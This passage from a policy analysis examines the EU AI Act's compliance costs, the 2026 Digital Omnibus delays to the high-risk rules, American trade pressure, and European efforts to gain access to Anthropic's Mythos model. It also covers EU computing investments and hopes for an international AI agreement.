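The rules affect frontier developers and ordinary companies differently. For frontier developers, the relative cost of complying depends on how much they spend on computing. The AI Act's strictest duties begin at 10^25 training operations, which take about 7 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At $2.50 an hour, that is about $17 million. If a developer needed ten specialists to handle its European duties, at $300,000 each a year, their $3 million would equal nearly a fifth of that training bill, but only about 0.02% of the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2025.

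Compliance could hurt a European laboratory that has just reached the threshold, as the invented team shows, but it is cheap compared with catching up. Spending even a tenth of what OpenAI spends on computing would take $1.6 billion a year, more than 500 times the cost of the ten specialists. Europe's shortage of capital on that scale is a much bigger obstacle to building frontier models than the AI Act. Mistral's record funding round came a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the Act did not put its investors off.

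Regulation could matter more for companies that use AI or build products on it. *Breaking Barriers, Boosting Growth*, a paper by Guinea, Sharma and colleagues for the pro-trade think tank ECIPE, reports that only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted AI by the end of 2024. The Commission's target is 75% by 2030. Small companies are far behind large ones. Many companies would be subject to the high-risk rules as users even if they never trained a model. Some also lose access to tools. For example, Meta's licence stops a start-up in Berlin from building on Llama models that one in London can use.

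Guinea and colleagues find that companies use less digital technology in EU countries with more restrictions on digital trade and services. They conclude that regulation holds back adoption, but their evidence is a correlation, and richer countries may have both lighter rules and more technology. The GDPR applies in every member state, yet Finland scores 51% on their index of technology use and Romania 15.5%. Differences that large must come mostly from national rules, wealth, skills and the kinds of companies each country has, rather than from EU law.

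## Why the EU has softened some rules and kept others

The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems but kept its timetable for general-purpose models. Worry about growth explains much of the delay, because European manufacturers, banks and employers would have borne a large share of the costs. American pressure explains less, since the EU kept the rules that matter most to American frontier developers. Dependence on American technology makes strict enforcement riskier, because a supplier or the US government could retaliate. But it also makes the rules more valuable, because Europe has few other ways to influence how companies build the models it uses.

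### What the AI Omnibus changed

The European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before most of the high-risk rules were due to begin. Negotiators hoped to reach a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached one in early May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The EU published the law on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later, six days before the high-risk rules had been due to begin.

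The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made these main changes:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
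| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take steps to support it |
| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Same dates |

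The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards were ready, and by the two new dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

The delay will have some permanent effects. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Among systems sold before the requirements apply, only those meant for public authorities must comply even if their design stays the same, and they have until 2 August 2030. Because software changes often, the effect of the delay will depend largely on which changes regulators count as significant.

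The law also lets the Commission exempt products from particular duties when the safety laws for those products protect people equally well. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement that the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) republished, calls these decisions implementing acts. The final text requires delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block, so the Commission has less freedom to grant exemptions than the statement implies.

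The new bans made the AI Act stricter. They were not in the Commission's proposal, but support for them grew in January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to generate sexualised images of women and children. They apply to apps designed to make such images, and they also stop a company from selling a general image generator in the EU if users can easily and repeatedly make such images with it and the company has not taken reasonable precautions.

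### The case for and against the delay

Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, said the law would give companies legal certainty and help the single market grow. More specifically, according to the preamble, the standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Companies would therefore have had to spend money meeting requirements whose details nobody had settled.

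Opponents thought the EU was giving up protections that people needed. A coalition of 127 civil society groups and trade unions asked the Commission to drop its plans, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes AI-written articles. The site also reported that Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, had warned that someone refused a loan by a biased model might never learn of the bias and have no recourse. That is slightly overstated, because the GDPR already gives people some rights over fully automated credit decisions. But the AI Act would make lenders' software suppliers test for bias in advance, and borrowers will now wait 16 months longer for that protection.

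The practical argument for some delay is strong, but it is uncomfortable for the EU because European standards bodies and governments caused the problem by missing their own deadlines.

### Why the rules for models survived

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause before the Act's key duties began. The duties on models were due to start the next month. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause or grace period. Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems but not those for models. ComplexDiscovery noted just after the Council's vote that the AI Office's full enforcement role also stayed on schedule.

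Developers of general-purpose models got one small concession. The Commission lost its power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act. Such approval would have given the code general validity across the EU. According to the preamble, these codes have only limited legal effect.

The different dates largely reflect how ready each set of rules was. By August 2025 the Commission had published the Code of Practice and set up the AI Office, while the high-risk rules still lacked standards and, in many countries, a supervisor. The duties on models had been in force for three months when the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, so developers had already done some of the work to comply. The negotiations also overlapped with the release of Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed governments, which made it a bad time to propose weaker rules for frontier models.

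But late standards only justify a delay, and the AI Omnibus also changed the rules themselves. It removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and extended relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. Europe has a big machinery industry, and the chief executives of Siemens and SAP had called for changes to the EU's AI rules in 2025. These exemptions fit the theory that governments go easier on domestic producers, but imperfectly, because American companies that sell hiring software in Europe also get more time to comply, and Mistral still has to follow the rules for models.

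Majone's theory that the Commission seeks a larger role through regulation also fits the AI Omnibus better than the delay alone suggests. The law delayed work that fell mostly to national authorities, but it expanded the Commission's own. It made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and put the office in charge of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect these companies' premises in the EU and fine them up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they refuse to cooperate.

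### American threats and American actions

The United States has objected to EU digital rules under several presidents, but the Trump administration has tied its objections to tariffs and visas. These were the main events of 2025:

| Date | What the US government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry | The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration |
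| 21 February | Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes and rules | Tariffs on EU goods came that spring, but on other grounds |
| April | The US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice | The Commission published the Code in July |
| 25 August | Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries with digital rules he considered discriminatory | No such limits on the EU that year |
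| 24 November | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in digital rules | The Commission fined X eleven days later |
| 16 December | The US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral, SAP and Spotify among others | No such fees that year |
| 23 December | The State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation | The bans took effect |

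The visa bans are the clearest case of Washington imposing a sanction over digital rules, while most of the other entries are threats. The bans concerned the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act, and none of the five people banned was a serving EU official, as Breton had left the Commission in 2024. Trump did impose tariffs, but he justified them mainly by trade deficits. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports and agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but did not promise to change the AI Act.

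This pressure probably did not cause the AI Omnibus. According to EEAS, EU leaders called for action on competitiveness in October 2024, before Trump's election, and the Commission has since proposed ten packages of simpler rules, which also cover areas that have little to do with American technology companies, such as farming and chemicals. A law written to please the US government would probably have relaxed the duties on frontier models, and it would not have included a ban prompted by an American chatbot.

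Some evidence does point to American pressure. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that EU officials had been talking to the Trump administration about adjustments to the AI Act. On the day of Vance's speech, the Commission also announced in its annual programme that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. The Commission prepares that programme weeks in advance, so the speech can't have caused the withdrawal, but officials already knew what the new administration thought of such laws. European industry disliked the directive too.

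Pressure can also affect enforcement without changing a law. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly delayed a fine on Google for several days because its trade commissioner feared it would harm the tariff talks. It then fined the company €2.95 billion. This suggests that American threats made the Commission more careful about timing but did not stop it from imposing a large fine.

The change that American developers would probably value most is still pending. A separate Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, partly to clarify when companies may train AI on personal data. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that disagreement over the proposal's content had delayed a vote planned for 29 June.

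### Who could use Mythos

Europe's dependence became concrete in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The company initially limited a preview to about 40 organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the preview completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). A bank with access could repair its systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

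JPMorgan was the only bank in the first group given access to Anthropic's Mythos model, though other large American banks soon joined, S&P Global reported. Eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that the head of Germany's central bank argued that all relevant institutions should get the model, to avoid distorting competition. Anthropic had planned to include European banks "soon", according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026).

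The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited five months for access to Anthropic's AI. The Commission met the company four or five times, and officials flew to San Francisco to press their case, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had offered access by early June, but the two sides had not yet agreed on the conditions. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, and the EU had to raise the matter with the White House.

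Some early testers, such as the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the preview throughout the US order (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Washington eased the order on 30 June, but let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to approved American government bodies and members of the company's testing programme, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

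On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Techzine reports that ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

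The AI Act may have helped ENISA get access to Mythos. In the spring, a Commission spokesman said the AI Office would use its new powers from August to get access if necessary, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. ENISA got access less than six weeks after those powers began. But Anthropic had already agreed in principle in June, and the main obstacle after that was American.

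The legal threat was also weaker than it sounded. The Commission can evaluate models on the European market, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5 there. The Commission could have replied that Fable 5, which was on sale, is the same model with more restrictions. Even then, the evaluation power is meant for checking whether a developer follows the law, and it would not obviously let ENISA use the model to search European power grids for flaws.

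The AI Act doesn't seem to be why Europeans waited, since Britain has no such law and its banks had trouble too. Some British financial institutions had reportedly gained access by early June, but in mid-July Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* reported that UK banks could not use the model. The June order may explain the change.

### Bargaining power on each side

The EU's strongest asset is its consumer market, which gives it power over companies that want to sell there but much less over the US government. In June, Anthropic wanted to serve Europeans but the US government would not let it, so the prospect of losing European customers could not change the company's behaviour.

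ASML is the source of leverage that Europeans mention most often after their market. The Dutch company is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so Nvidia's best products depend on it. But this leverage is hard to use, partly because the Dutch government, not the Commission, decides on ASML's export licences. The machines also contain important American parts, including light sources made in San Diego, which gives Washington leverage over ASML too. If exports stopped, chip factories in Taiwan could keep running the machines they already own for some time, while ASML would lose sales at once and Europe would soon run short of chips. Cutting off supply is therefore a last resort for a very serious conflict and a poor response to a dispute over model evaluations.

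The United States has more ways to apply pressure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%, according to a 2025 estimate by Synergy Research Group. Washington can also restrict chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to 17 of the EU's 27 members. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply. European dependence is therefore a problem even under presidents who are friendlier to the EU.

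The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June withdrawal a "wake-up call" and urges European governments to prioritise control of their digital dependencies. A full American cut-off would still do the United States serious harm, since its technology companies earn a great deal in Europe and customers would be pushed towards Chinese or European suppliers. Both sides therefore have reasons to avoid a real break. The EU is still vulnerable because Washington can interrupt one important model for a few weeks with little harm to itself, and Brussels has no comparable option.

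### Paying for computing power

The Commission's main answer is to build more capacity in Europe. At the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, including €150 billion pledged by companies and investors. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for four or five AI gigafactories, which are data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, but the formal call for bids slipped from late that year into 2026.

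Mistral's site near Paris needs 44 megawatts for 13,800 chips. At that rate, a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would need about 320 megawatts, and five would need about 1,600, a little over 5% of the capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. That would be a large increase for Europe, but the plan's €20 billion is less than a year and a half of OpenAI's computing costs at their 2025 level. Most of the chips would probably come from Nvidia, so the gigafactories would reduce Europe's dependence on American clouds more than on American hardware.

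So far the results are mostly in public research. JUPITER, a supercomputer in the German town of Jülich with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, opened in September 2025. Researchers used another EU-backed machine, in Barcelona, to train EuroLLM, an open model that covers all 24 official EU languages. Training its 9-billion-parameter version on about 4 trillion tokens took an estimated 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. EuroLLM is useful for languages that commercial developers may neglect, but it is very far from the frontier.

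The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to deal with other obstacles, such as slow permits and scarce electricity. The Commission announced it in April 2025 and originally planned to propose it by early 2026. The goal is to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Faster permits would help private investors who already have money, but would do little about the shortage of very large European funding rounds.

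The Commission is also putting more effort into the use of AI. In June 2026 it appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as special envoy for industrial AI, and Uuk reports that he is preparing a blueprint for a strategy. Focusing on industrial use may serve Europe better than competing to build frontier models, because it already has strong manufacturers. But those manufacturers would rely on American or Chinese models unless Mistral or another European developer can supply good enough ones.

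### The push for a global agreement

An international agreement would ease the EU's problem, since European companies could no longer complain that rivals elsewhere had no comparable rules, and Washington would have less reason to call the rules an attack on its industry. In September 2026, von der Leyen called for pacing the development of the most advanced models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). In November, European leaders met Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Geoffrey Hinton in Dublin and discussed how to build an AI industry while managing its dangers (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026).

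The American midterms have encouraged Brussels to try again for a pact. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU hopes a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make one more likely. Von der Leyen sees an opportunity in working with the new Congress, though she expects it to take time. Virkkunen says the EU is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of an incident that crosses borders.

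Relying on Congress for an international agreement looks optimistic. The president conducts American foreign policy, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, a higher bar than the 60-vote threshold that already blocks most AI bills. Democrats can press the White House but can't sign an agreement themselves. The United States has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, so even a signature might not lead to binding rules.

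The US government also wants to turn Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, into a broader agreement on economic security. EU countries objected to the proposal's vague definitions, its terminology on superintelligence and the limits it might place on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Pax Silica would mainly secure chips and materials among partners, whereas the EU wants common rules on model safety.

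A safety pact without China would also leave a large gap, because Chinese developers are close to the frontier. The EU would find it easiest to agree on details with the rich democracies in the G7, but China is not a member. The G20 and the United Nations include China, but the G20 works by consensus and most UN resolutions on AI are not binding.
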